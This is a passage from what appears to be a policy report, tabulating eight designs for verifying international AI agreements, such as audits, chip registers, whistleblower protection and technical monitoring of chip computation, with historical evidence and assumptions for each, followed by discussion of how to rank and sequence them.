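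| 2 | Audits backed by market penalties, for countries that need the market | India and Thailand corrected serious problems, though India later slipped back | Countries that host data centres would value chips as much as airlines value routes |
| 3 | Audits combined with practical help | Nigeria gained 21 points, but results for very small states are largely unmeasured | Enough AI experts would be available to lend |
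| 4 | Chip registers and inspections of declared data centres | Nothing directly | Nuclear inspections suggest that accounting works for declared material |
| 5 | Protected whistleblowers and national intelligence | Nothing directly | Nuclear history supports intelligence, while the effect of whistleblower programmes is uncertain |
| 6 | Technical monitoring of what chips compute | Nothing | Prototypes would have to withstand a determined government |
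| 7 | Market penalties against countries that host frontier developers | Russia kept its leased aircraft despite severe penalties | The United States and China would have even more reason to resist |
| 8 | Declarations that nobody checks | Fewer than half of states reported any differences between 1984 and 1994 | Governments would report AI failings no more readily |

The table has no row for publishing results because the effect of publishing is hard to separate from that of audits and penalties. But publishing costs little, and other governments need the results to apply a penalty or offer help.

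Ranking the designs by how much damage each might prevent would change the order. One secretly trained model could matter more than dozens of understaffed regulators, and only the designs ranked fourth to sixth could find it. Governments could start the audits, the chip register and whistleblower protection now with existing methods. The technical monitoring first needs trials between friendly countries, which would have to start years before rivals could rely on the results.
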